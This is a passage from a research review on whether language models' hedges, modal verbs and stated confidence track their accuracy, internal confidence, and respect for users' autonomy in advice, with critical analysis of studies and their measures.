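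The more accurate models kept a steadier order (a correlation of 0.75 across the seven models). All seven date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The instruction to include one marker is also a limitation here, because a model with no particular doubt still had to choose a phrase. The researchers partly made up for this by treating answers without any marker as a separate category.

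### Hedges in explanations

Everything so far concerns the answers that users read. Several researchers have also looked for signs of error in the text that models write to reach a decision or explain one.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* examines how four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, explained the labels they gave to teachers' remarks in maths lessons. Each label identified a remark's purpose, such as restating a student's words or pressing for a reason, and each explanation was about a sentence long. Across 30,300 explanations, LIWC's tentative words ("might", "could") and insight words ("think", "know") were more common when the label was wrong. Causal words such as "because" were more common when the label was right, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12 when it was wrong.

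At such low rates, if an explanation has about 20 words, a causal word appears in roughly one of every 28 explanations of right labels and one of every 42 explanations of wrong ones. A difference that small is of little use for checking a particular label.

The paper's example of a wrong explanation also shows how the count can mislead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a teacher was clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The paper presents "might" as a sign of the model's own uncertainty. But the doubt is about the volume of a floating object, which is part of the classroom discussion, and nothing in the sentence suggests doubt about the label. The sentence also contains "because", which is supposed to mark a correct label.

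Insight words have the same problem, since an explanation may mention "thinking" because the teacher asked students about their thinking. Remarks about tentative ideas may also be harder to label. Tentative words would then predict errors even if they didn't express any doubt on the model's part.

Classifiers trained on the whole vocabulary of the explanations did better, and the best one told right labels from wrong ones 81% of the time. However, the most useful words for particular labels included "verbatim" and "classmate". A classifier can use such words to judge whether the explanation fits the label's definition, without measuring uncertainty.

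### Hedges in reasoning traces

The explanations in that study justify a label the model has given. Hedges seem to do more in reasoning traces, which are longer and come before the answer. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, compared hedges with signs of checking, such as "verify" or "let me check", on the theory that doubt matters less if the model follows it up. Their measure is

HVR = h/(v + 1)

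where h is the number of hedges in the trace and v is the number of checking expressions. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, and one with six hedges and five checks scores 1. Because models differ in vocabulary, the researchers built a separate word list for each model from 90 of its traces, without using information about which answers were right.

Researchers tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. About a quarter of the traces had no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to a right answer. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that traces with at least one hedge led to a right answer about 75% of the time.

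In Sadi and colleagues' study of final answers, three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge. Here, only about 5% of wrong answers followed a trace without a hedge, but about 70% of right answers also had one somewhere in the trace. A long trace gives a model many chances to write "maybe", so a hedge is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, while the absence of any hedge is strong evidence that it is right. In a short final answer, the presence of a hedge tends to be more informative than its absence.

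Applying the earlier shortcut to these rounded shares gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.95 − 0.70)/2, or about 0.63, for the mere presence of a hedge. The full ratio averaged 0.75 across the 21 pairings of model and question set.

How often a trace had no hedges depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Text available | Traces without a hedge | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
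| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT OSS 120B | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

Gemini's last figure is based on only 7 answers, 4 of them right, which is too few to mean much. For the three commercial models, the companies released only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit hedges that were in the original. The rule "no hedge, probably right" therefore has to be checked separately for each model.

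Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 hedge-free traces that ended in a wrong answer. They attributed 46 of them to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions, and so estimated the true accuracy at 99.4%. The uncorrected 96.1% is the safer figure, because they checked only the apparent failures, and a faulty key can also mark a wrong answer as correct.

Trace length is a more serious complication, because hard questions tend to produce long traces, which have more room for hedges. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.70. When Pandey and colleagues combined their ratio with the model's stated percentage confidence, the AUROC was 0.79. Using length instead of the ratio gave 0.78, and the difference could be chance. Hedges may therefore add little to a word count as a predictor of errors. Comparing traces of similar length would show how much they add.

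Individual hedging words predict errors less reliably than the total number of hedges. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) used the words in a trace to predict whether the answer was right. "Perhaps" predicted errors in Nemotron and in a version of Llama trained on reasoning. It had no weight in a similar version of Qwen, even though it occurred more than 90,000 times. The regression gave no weight to any of the single words listed for that model, so the result may reflect the regression rather than the word "perhaps".

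Words that suggest a model is reconsidering can also appear after its answer is fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a trace where the model settles on its answer, then compares how sentences open before and after it. In all three models, "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after that point, so a user who sees "wait" halfway down a trace can't infer that the model is still deciding. This is compatible with Pandey and colleagues' result, because hard questions could produce more of these words overall even if no single "wait" marks a real change of mind.

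The gap between traces and answers may exist because raters judge the answer. If they penalise doubt, as DeVilling argues, post-training would remove hedges mainly from the text they see. But the studies of traces and of final answers used different models, questions and word lists, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Counting hedges in both texts for the same questions would settle whether models leave out of the reply doubts they express in the reasoning.

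## Whether hedges follow a model's own confidence

An unhedged wrong answer may still match the model's confidence, which a test against accuracy can't detect. A model may also use hedges differently from people. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was about 90% sure, most readers would misunderstand it, since people put "perhaps" at about 50%, but anyone who knew the habit could still tell how confident the model was. Comparing hedges with the model's own confidence allows for both cases. The two kinds of test can give different results even when models state their confidence outright. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence is more closely related to whether a model commits to an answer than to whether the answer is right.

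### One question, twenty more answers

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for a private but consistent vocabulary of this kind in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered questions from 11 sets, which ranged from obscure facts to school science. For each answer, the researchers drew 20 further answers to the same question from the same model. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared every sentence of the original answer with each of the 20. It gave a score x of 0 if the two agreed, 1 if they conflicted, and 0.5 if neither applied. The model's sampled confidence in a sentence s is

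conf(s) = 1 − (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_20)/20

If 14 of the new answers agree with the sentence, 4 conflict with it and 2 do neither, the scores add up to 5 and the sampled confidence is 0.75. The average confidence of a marker E is then

C(E) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s)

where the sum runs over the S sentences that contain E. Liu and Cohan calculated this separately for each model and question set, and treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too. Human readings of the words play no part in the calculation, so a model that used "perhaps" for near-certainty would do well as long as it did so regularly.

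Within one question set, a marker's average confidence predicted the sampled confidence of new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Between sets, the error was 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points, while that of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, rose only from 11 to 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors (8 and 12 points), but its choice of phrase revealed little about its confidence because its markers' averages were similar, with a standard deviation of only about 8% of their mean.

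The averages for six of Qwen3-32B's hedges depend heavily on the questions. PopQA and SimpleQA contain hard factual questions, HaluEval contains questions about whether a given answer is made up, and SciQ contains school science questions.

| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
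| apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

On PopQA, the model's average confidence was 16 points higher when it wrote "probably" than when it wrote "possibly". But its average confidence for "possibly" was 36 points higher on SciQ than on PopQA, so it was more confident when it wrote "possibly" about science than when it wrote "probably" about an obscure film. In eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a marker's average confidence on a question set and the model's accuracy on that set was at least 0.60, so the confidence behind a given word largely follows the difficulty of the questions.

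### How unhedged sentences steady the ranking

The order of the markers looks much more stable than their values. When Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by average confidence and compared the rankings between question sets, the median correlation across the 13 models was 0.77. Without the unhedged sentences, it fell to 0.39.

| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
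|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Suppose, for example, that a model has only two hedges and they swap places between two question sets, giving a rank correlation of −1. If unhedged sentences rank first in both sets, including them raises the correlation to +0.5, although the hedges are as inconsistent as before. For most of these models, then, the dependable distinction is between hedging and not hedging. Only Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B ranked their markers as consistently without the unhedged sentences as with them.

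The most common hedges may be more consistent than these averages suggest. Qwen3-32B's correlation without unhedged sentences is only 0.27, yet "might" and "possibly" have the two lowest values among the six hedges above in ten of the 11 question sets. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from near-synonyms such as "likely" and "presumably" switching order, and some from phrases that hardly express doubt. GPT-5's markers, for example, include "often", which describes frequency in a sentence about colder oceans being "often more hostile" to algae.

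Even if the order of hedges were stable, a reader could infer little about the confidence behind a single sentence, because confidence varies so much among sentences with the same hedge. On PopQA, the standard deviations for "probably" and "possibly" are 0.18 and 0.16. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, a random sentence with "probably" has higher sampled confidence than a random sentence with "possibly" about three times out of four.

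Two features of the method could also have weakened the link. The prompt asked for hedges, as in some of the tests against accuracy, so some of them may not express any doubt. Sampled confidence also measures repetition, so a model that repeatedly expresses doubt can score as confident. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the sentence received a sampled confidence of 1.00. That score would result if the other 20 answers expressed the same uncertainty, because they would all agree with the sentence.

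### Expressed uncertainty inside the network

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, examined explanations that OpenAI models gave when judging political statements, and found that assertive wording was only weakly related to the models' internal certainty. They scored assertiveness with a model trained on 800 human-rated texts instead of using a word list, so words missing from a list can't easily explain the weak relationship.

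Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the source of hedged wording in the model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes text. They needed to measure the model's uncertainty separately from the uncertainty its wording expressed.

For the first, they used semantic entropy. The researchers sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

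H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Take their example question, which asks for the 29th largest city in England. If ten answers all name Bournemouth, H is 0. If six name Bournemouth and two other cities get two answers each, H is 0.95 (using natural logarithms), and ten different cities give 2.30. Rephrasing an answer doesn't raise the entropy, because paraphrases fall into the same group.

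For the second, a larger language model rated how much doubt each answer expressed, so that "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" would score higher than "Bournemouth". Ji and colleagues then took the questions that had drawn the most doubtful and the most assured answers, and recorded the activations h at the last word or word-piece of each question. At each layer, they subtracted one average from the other:

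r = mean of h (doubtful answers) − mean of h (assured answers)

After scaling r to length 1, they had a direction that could be added to the activations while the model was answering:

h ← h + α × r

A positive α made the answers sound less certain and a negative α made them sound more certain, and the effect grew with the size of α. This worked in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, though Qwen2.5 responded less than the others. A direction extracted from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

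The researchers also compared how uncertain the models sounded, without steering, with their semantic entropy.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Refusals on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 14.0% |

The first three columns of figures are correlations. Refusals lower them, because a model that says "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain but has a semantic entropy near zero, since all its answers mean the same. Ji and colleagues call this an artefact of the measure. It makes the value of 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B harder to interpret as evidence that the model's wording is unrelated to its uncertainty. But refusals can't fully explain the low correlations, because Mistral refused about as rarely as the larger Llama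 on PopQA and still had a correlation of only 0.15.

Refusals also limit what the correlations can show about hedges. Ji and colleagues note that the models rarely expressed doubt without refusing to answer. Much of the variation in how uncertain the models sounded must therefore have come from whether they answered at all, and little from words such as "perhaps".

### What steering leaves open

By adjusting the direction, the researchers changed how sure an answer sounded without giving the model any new information about the question. This is good evidence that hedging depends partly on style and not only on what the model knows. Together with the modest correlations, it suggests that training could also make a model sound surer or more hesitant without changing its knowledge by the same amount.

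Steering shows that activity along the direction can change the wording, but not what causes that activity in ordinary use. The cause could be the model's uncertainty, the subject of the question or a learned tone, so steering doesn't rule out that hedges follow the model's confidence. Adding the direction might even change the uncertainty itself. Researchers could check this by sampling answers with and without steering to see whether steering makes them vary more.

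The direction may also do more than control hedging. Ji and colleagues tried to reduce confident errors by adding more of it when semantic entropy was high and the wording was assured. On average, Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of answers, but its refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. On TriviaQA, pushing the activations in a random direction achieved most of the improvement, reducing confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction. On the other two datasets, the real direction clearly did better.

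*The Value Axis* (2026) suggests that directions like this one could be part of a more general signal of whether the model is on the right track. Successful steering can't rule that out, because a direction can work well enough for steering without being fully separate from the directions for other features (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

### "Might" in a story about boxes

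In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) controlled the reason for doubt by giving a small model, Qwen3-4B, short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. The model had to complete a sentence about where the object was. It sounded certain in 14% of the stories that left the answer open.

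Mazzaccara and colleagues then identified 20 internal features that were more active in the open stories and made the model more likely to write "might" or "could". Suppressing these features cut correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%, and amplifying them corrected 32 of 34 answers that had been too certain. Suppressing the corresponding features for certainty changed nothing, so the researchers concluded that the model asserts by default and hedges only when these 20 features override that default.

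The stories that activated these features did leave the answer open, which counts against treating hedges as pure habit. But the uncertainty was in the story, and a model that detects that a pencil might be in either of two boxes may still fail to detect that it lacks a birth date. Amplifying the features also softened a claim that nobody would doubt, changing "someone can start a fire using kindling" to "someone could start a fire using kindling".

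Amplifying the same features changed other expressions of uncertainty to very different degrees. When the task allowed "I don't know", amplification turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into that reply. When the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of the open stories, and amplification lowered only 1 of 241 such ratings. Evidence about the numbers a model states may therefore not apply to its hedges. This is a problem because most activation studies from 2026 concern numbers or ratings.

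### Ratings on request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a larger model. The researchers worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then chose a confidence category. The answers were only a few words long and contained no hedges, so the model couldn't have based its rating on words like "maybe" in its own answer.

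The researchers copied the activations at the line break just after an answer the model had rated low, and inserted them at the same place after an answer it had rated high. The second answer's rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activations between two highly rated answers did not lower the rating. The activations also explained differences in the ratings that the probabilities of the answer's words did not. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates an answer as it produces it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

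This is the best evidence against the view that expressions of confidence are only a matter of style. It shows that a model can assess its own answer and report that assessment. Hedges could be based on the same assessment, but nobody has yet shown that they are when the user hasn't asked how confident the model is.

Other studies suggest that a model's stated confidence often distorts its internal judgement. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model predicted events and was right only 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence. A simple classifier using the model's activations gave much more accurate percentages. The classifier was no better at separating right predictions from wrong ones (both had an AUROC of about 0.76), so the model's stated confidence ranked its predictions usefully, but its highest values were too high.

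*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the activations that tracks accuracy and another, almost at right angles to it, that tracks stated confidence. Researchers can therefore adjust one with little direct effect on the other. The two can still be correlated in use, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes.

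Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence ratings to a few components in the middle and later layers of two 3-billion-parameter models. Steering ten of these components in Qwen2.5-3B cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on PopQA from 49 points to 11. But when a model is overconfident throughout, lowering every rating can achieve much of this improvement without showing a reader which answers to doubt.

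### Prompts and training for faithful wording

Developers who want wording to follow confidence need a way to score the match. The usual score for a response with L sentences is

F = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |d(s) − conf(s)|

where d(s) is how decisive sentence s sounds to people, from 0 to 1, as estimated by a language model. GPT-5 answered one PopQA question with "It was likely Brent", and all its sampled answers agreed. Sentences with "likely" have an average decisiveness of about 0.71, which would give F = 1 − |0.71 − 1.00| = 0.71. To stop a model from scoring well just because it is nearly always confident, researchers average F evenly over levels of confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and wording unrelated to confidence scores about 0.5.

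The simplest remedy is to tell the model in a prompt that it has excellent awareness of its own uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that samples answers to estimate confidence, looks up a matching hedge in a table based partly on Vogel and colleagues' human averages, and trains the model on answers that contain the hedge. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, which Liu and Cohan also worked on, compares both with a method that first trains the model to attach accurate confidence scores to its sentences. This training also rewards the model for correctly judging how faithful its scores are. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the answer with hedges that fit the scores.

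| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prompt about self-awareness | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Trained scores, then rewriting | 0.82 | 0.83 |

These figures are averages over ten question sets, using a refined version of the score. GPT-5 reached only 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with the special prompt. The two-stage method's training data was 2,000 questions, all from PopQA, but it worked about as well on mathematics and other subjects. It also preserved accuracy, whereas fine-tuning on hedged answers reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 38%.

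The prompt improves hedging less than it seems to. When Liu and Cohan tried it on four models, each model's average confidence became more similar across different markers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of these averages fell from 29% of their mean to 13%. A model can appear more faithful overall by hedging more of its low-confidence answers, even if its choice of hedge matches its confidence no better than before.

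Training a model to express its confidence doesn't always work either. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently it answers. The planned experiment failed. A modified version succeeded, but because the changes were made after that failure, it needs to be repeated on new data.

### Restored meaning or new convention

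This kind of training could draw on a signal the model already had, or it could teach the model a new format. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers some evidence for the first. After a model was trained to state its confidence, it adjusted the number by different amounts on different questions, depending on information built up during its reasoning. Learning only a new format would not explain this variation. According to the paper, the number is still not necessarily the true probability of a correct answer.

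The hedges themselves are closer to a convention. In the two-stage method, "perhaps" depends on the first model's confidence because the developers gave the rewriting model a list of phrases for each range of scores. If they base the list on how people interpret these phrases, the hedges also match what readers understand by them. The method meets the requirement that hedging should increase as confidence falls, even on PopQA, which is a hard case because it asks for the birthplaces of obscure people, and reference works state these without hedging.

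But this approach defines faithful wording narrowly. "You could perhaps shorten the introduction" may be a tactful way to give advice the model would repeat 20 times out of 20, but it would get a lower score for sounding unsure. A developer who changed the list could also attach "perhaps" to a different range of confidence, and readers couldn't tell from the answer that its meaning had changed.

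## Whether modal verbs show respect for a user's autonomy

In advice, a soft modal may have more to do with the user's freedom than with the model's confidence. People tend to resist messages full of commands and words of obligation, but a large study of relationship advice gives good reason to doubt that a model respects its users' autonomy just because it rarely writes "must" or "should".

### Modal verbs in relationship advice

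*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) uses posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum, where readers vote on one another's comments. Van Nuenen selected 11,565 posts from late 2025 and early 2026 that had at least one popular comment of 200 characters or more. Four small or low-cost models answered each post, given only its text and no instructions, and van Nuenen compared their answers with the highest-scoring comment.

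The measure for modal verbs is a ratio:

M = d / (d + e)

Here d is the number of deontic modals ("should", "must", "ought", "need to", "have to") and e is the number of epistemic ones ("might", "could", "may", "would", "can"). A second ratio compares words such as "leave" and "divorce" with words such as "stay" and "communicate" in the same way. A third compares phrases that support taking action with phrases that only affirm or sympathise.

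| Measure | Reddit comments | DeepSeek v3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic modal ratio | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Leave ratio | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Action to validation | 5:1 | 0.4:1 | 0.3:1 | 0.2:1 | 0.2:1 |

The first row fits the shortage of obligation words that Hart and colleagues found in other genres. But the ratio can also fall when a writer adds options. A comment with four "shoulds" and six "coulds" scores 0.40, while a longer answer with four "shoulds" and 36 "coulds" scores 0.10, although it contains just as many instructions.

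GPT-4.1-nano uses the fewest obligation words of the five models, which would make it the most respectful adviser if fewer such words meant more respect. Van Nuenen comes closer to the opposite view, arguing that the models identify harm in a relationship but stop short of telling users that they are free to act on it.

### Permission in plain words

In one of the posts, a woman writes that her husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter calls this controlling behaviour and writes, "You are allowed to have friends". The commenter adds that she doesn't need his permission to live her life, then tells her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano calls her frustration understandable and suggests an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling.

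The Reddit comment is much more forceful, but it gives her an option the model leaves out. GPT-4.1-nano's suggestions are gentle, and they all assume she will stay and work on the marriage.

The modal ratio can't capture this difference. "You are allowed to have friends", "You can leave" and "You don't have to stay" are all ways of telling someone that she is free, but they affect the ratio differently. The first contains no word from either list, so it leaves the ratio unchanged. The second lowers it, just as "it might rain" would, because "can" is on the epistemic list. The third raises it because it contains "have to".

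Soft wording can also make a person feel more obligated. The models suggested seeing things from the partner's side, with phrases such as "consider her feelings", much more often than the commenters did. Ministral did so 32 times as often and GPT-4.1-nano 10 times as often. The commenters used such phrases only 0.01 times per 1,000 characters, so even Ministral's rate is about one in 3,000 characters. Still, one such phrase can make a woman whose husband times her shopping feel she should do more, when she has probably considered his feelings already.

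Van Nuenen measured permission separately, on a four-level scale: explicit permission ("you can leave"), conditional permission ("if he doesn't change, consider leaving"), affirmation of the person's worth ("you deserve better"), and sympathy ("that sounds really hard"). The Reddit comments had about five phrases of explicit or conditional permission for every one of affirmation or sympathy, while the models had about one for every four.

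Most of this contrast comes from sympathy, which the models expressed over 100 times as often as the commenters, so it is less informative than it looks. Suppose a comment gives permission five times and sympathises once, while a model gives permission five times and sympathises 20 times. Their ratios of permission to sympathy are 5:1 and 1:4, although both give the same amount of permission. The published ratios therefore show that the models sympathise far more, but not how much less permission they give. The leave ratio is better evidence that the models hold back.

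Two coders checked the word lists by comparing 50 pairs of human and AI answers. They judged which answer in each pair was more certain, which was more in favour of leaving and which sounded more like therapy. When both saw a clear difference, they nearly always agreed on its direction (24 of 25 pairs for certainty, 20 of 20 for leaving and 44 of 44 for therapeutic language). But in half the pairs, at least one coder saw no clear difference in certainty, even though all the pairs came from topics such as infidelity and controlling behaviour. The coders did not judge modal verbs or permission, so the two measures most relevant to autonomy were not checked against human judgement.

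### Imitating the forum

In a smaller test with 500 posts, van Nuenen asked the models to respond like a forum commenter. The gap between models and people shrank by 48% in hedging and by 38% in recommending that someone leave, but it grew by 77% in permission. DeepSeek adopted the role and told one man "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano began its answer to the same post with "I totally get where you're coming from".

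Hedging and permission can evidently change independently, so counting one is a poor way to measure the other. The size of the 77% figure is harder to interpret because the permission measure includes sympathy. A model that expresses more sympathy when playing a friendly commenter will seem to give less permission, even if it gives as much as before.

Van Nuenen thinks safety training is the most plausible reason for the models' reluctance, arguing that inability alone can't explain it if a model can write like the forum when asked. This argument works for DeepSeek's bluntness but not for permission, where the models' writing became less like the forum's when they were asked to imitate it, as it might if they had never learned what the commenters were doing. Van Nuenen acknowledges that the study can't separate the effects of safety training from those of training data or model design.

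### Clear cases and the Reddit baseline

Models might avoid directive advice because a post gives only one side of the story. To test this, van Nuenen selected 153 posts on which at least 70% of the qualifying comments favoured leaving. Many described abuse or infidelity. The top comments on these posts had a leave ratio of 0.87, while the models' ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.57. Van Nuenen concludes that the models have a ceiling on directive advice, however clear the situation is.

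The figures support only part of this. The four models' average leave ratio rose from about 0.30 across all posts to 0.46 on the clear ones, while the human ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.87. Both increased by about half, so the models stayed at a little over half the human level. The absolute gap widened, but the clear posts were chosen because people recommended leaving, which guarantees a high human figure. The models therefore seem to respond to how clear a case is, but from a much lower starting point.

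Failure to recognise harm doesn't explain the low starting point. On 891 posts, all four models put the problem in a harmful category, yet their leave ratio was only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the Reddit comments. The models' ratio was 0.28 on posts where none of them identified harm.

The Reddit level may not be the right benchmark. Users of the forum upvote blunt, confident comments, and van Nuenen chose it because such a strong local norm makes differences easy to measure. Friends and relatives probably give milder advice. The commenters know only what the poster told them, can't check whether the poster has anywhere to go, and rarely learn how things turned out. They may also agree more when a story is familiar. Controlling behaviour accounts for 28% of the high-consensus posts but only 8% of all posts.

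So the 0.40 describes popular comments on one American-leaning forum, and a comparison with trained counsellors could produce a much smaller gap, or none. The sample of models was also narrow, as it included no leading models of the time and none from Anthropic.

### Measures of the whole answer

Counting words from a list can't show whether advice leaves someone a real choice, so other researchers have had a judge, usually another language model, read the whole response.

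In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark, which builds on Brown and Levinson's politeness theory. Hart and colleagues used the benchmark's prompts to count obligation words. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model can go too far in leaving users free from interference, and they treat avoiding firm guidance when someone needs it as a form of sycophancy. One of their labels, "indirect language", covers hedging and suggestions in place of commands.

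GPT-4o decided whether the label applied to each answer to 3,027 personal questions. It applied the label to 87% of the answers from eight models and 20% of the human answers. As a check, three annotators who knew the project labelled 150 examples for each measure. Their majority label matched GPT-4o's more than 83% of the time, with a kappa of at least 0.65, so GPT-4o can recognise indirect wording fairly well. But the label doesn't record whether an answer called for firmer wording, so it can't show whether the indirectness was excessive.

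In one published example, someone with depression and social anxiety asks how to be more positive and friendly. A human answer recommends listing things to be grateful for at the start and end of each day, while GPT-4o's answer introduces "strategies that might help". GPT-4o's answer is presented as the sycophantic one, although nothing in the question calls for a command.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite fault in *Who's in Charge?*, looking for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In one form, which they call action distortion, a user hands over personal decisions and may end up acting against their own values. After an initial screening, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for this in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

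The rating instructions list phrases as cues. Questions such as "What feels right to you?" are collaborative. "You might consider..." is a recommendation and points to a mild rating, while "You should..." and "You need to..." are directives and point to a moderate or severe one. A directive still counts as one when it is hedged, as in "I would strongly advise." The rating depends less on these phrases than on how often the user delegates decisions and how much is at stake.

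To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the study's seven scales. Claude gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is a lenient measure on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Action distortion was one of the harder scales to match, and the researchers did not test the phrase cues separately.

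### Autonomy in counselling codes and need scales

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons for change, and its practitioners have long coded whether counsellors respect clients' autonomy. Trained coders using the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) classify what the counsellor says, and one category is emphasising autonomy. "Whether you quit is up to you" would qualify because it states who decides, but "might" or "could" alone would not.

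Even a good code can miss the effect of timing. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that session totals capture only part of what makes counselling good. Their simulated smokers become unwilling to continue if a counsellor keeps asking for a commitment too early. Once a smoker has expressed enough reasons to change, the counsellor's goal is to obtain a commitment, so a question that would have been pressure earlier can now help. Zhu and colleagues tested the simulation with three AI counsellors, one of them deliberately confrontational. It separated good counselling from bad more clearly than simpler simulated clients did. The test is a useful check, but it involved no real smokers.

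In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) set up 28 conversations between four models and seven simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. GPT-5.4 did all the scoring, using a version of the MITI and a scale based on self-determination theory. This version of the MITI allowed only one code per turn, even though the models' turns averaged roughly 280 to 590 words. A reminder that the decision was the caregiver's could easily go unrecorded if the turn received another code, and the published results include no separate score for emphasising autonomy.

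The need scale includes a score for autonomy support, from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-V3.2 received 5.29, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both received 4.9, and Mistral-Medium received 3.76. Chance would not easily explain these differences, but no person or second model checked the scores. The scale is meant to measure how a technology affects someone's sense of autonomy, and here a model estimated that effect for fictional people. Mistral also wrote the longest turns and was the quickest to offer solutions, and either could have lowered its score even if it used modal verbs the same way as the other models.

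Fonseca and colleagues also counted three behaviours likely to provoke reactance: claiming to understand without showing it, asking for trust too soon and offering empty reassurance. Unlike the human experiments on reactance, they did not look for words such as "must".

In Manir and Oates (2026), *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, the judges are four small models trained on synthetic dialogues. They score a response for autonomy support (A), dependency risk (D), coercion risk (C) and supportiveness (S), which a formula combines:

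U = A − D − 1.25C + 0.35S

The best system generated several responses and picked the one with the highest U. Its average U was 0.41, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. About four fifths of the gain came from the lower coercion score, and autonomy support barely changed (3.81 against 3.79). The same four models chose the system's responses and then graded them, which gave it an advantage. One human annotator compared 24 pairs and preferred the new system's response in 14, a result at least that good would occur by chance 27% of the time.

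### "You might consider" on different scales

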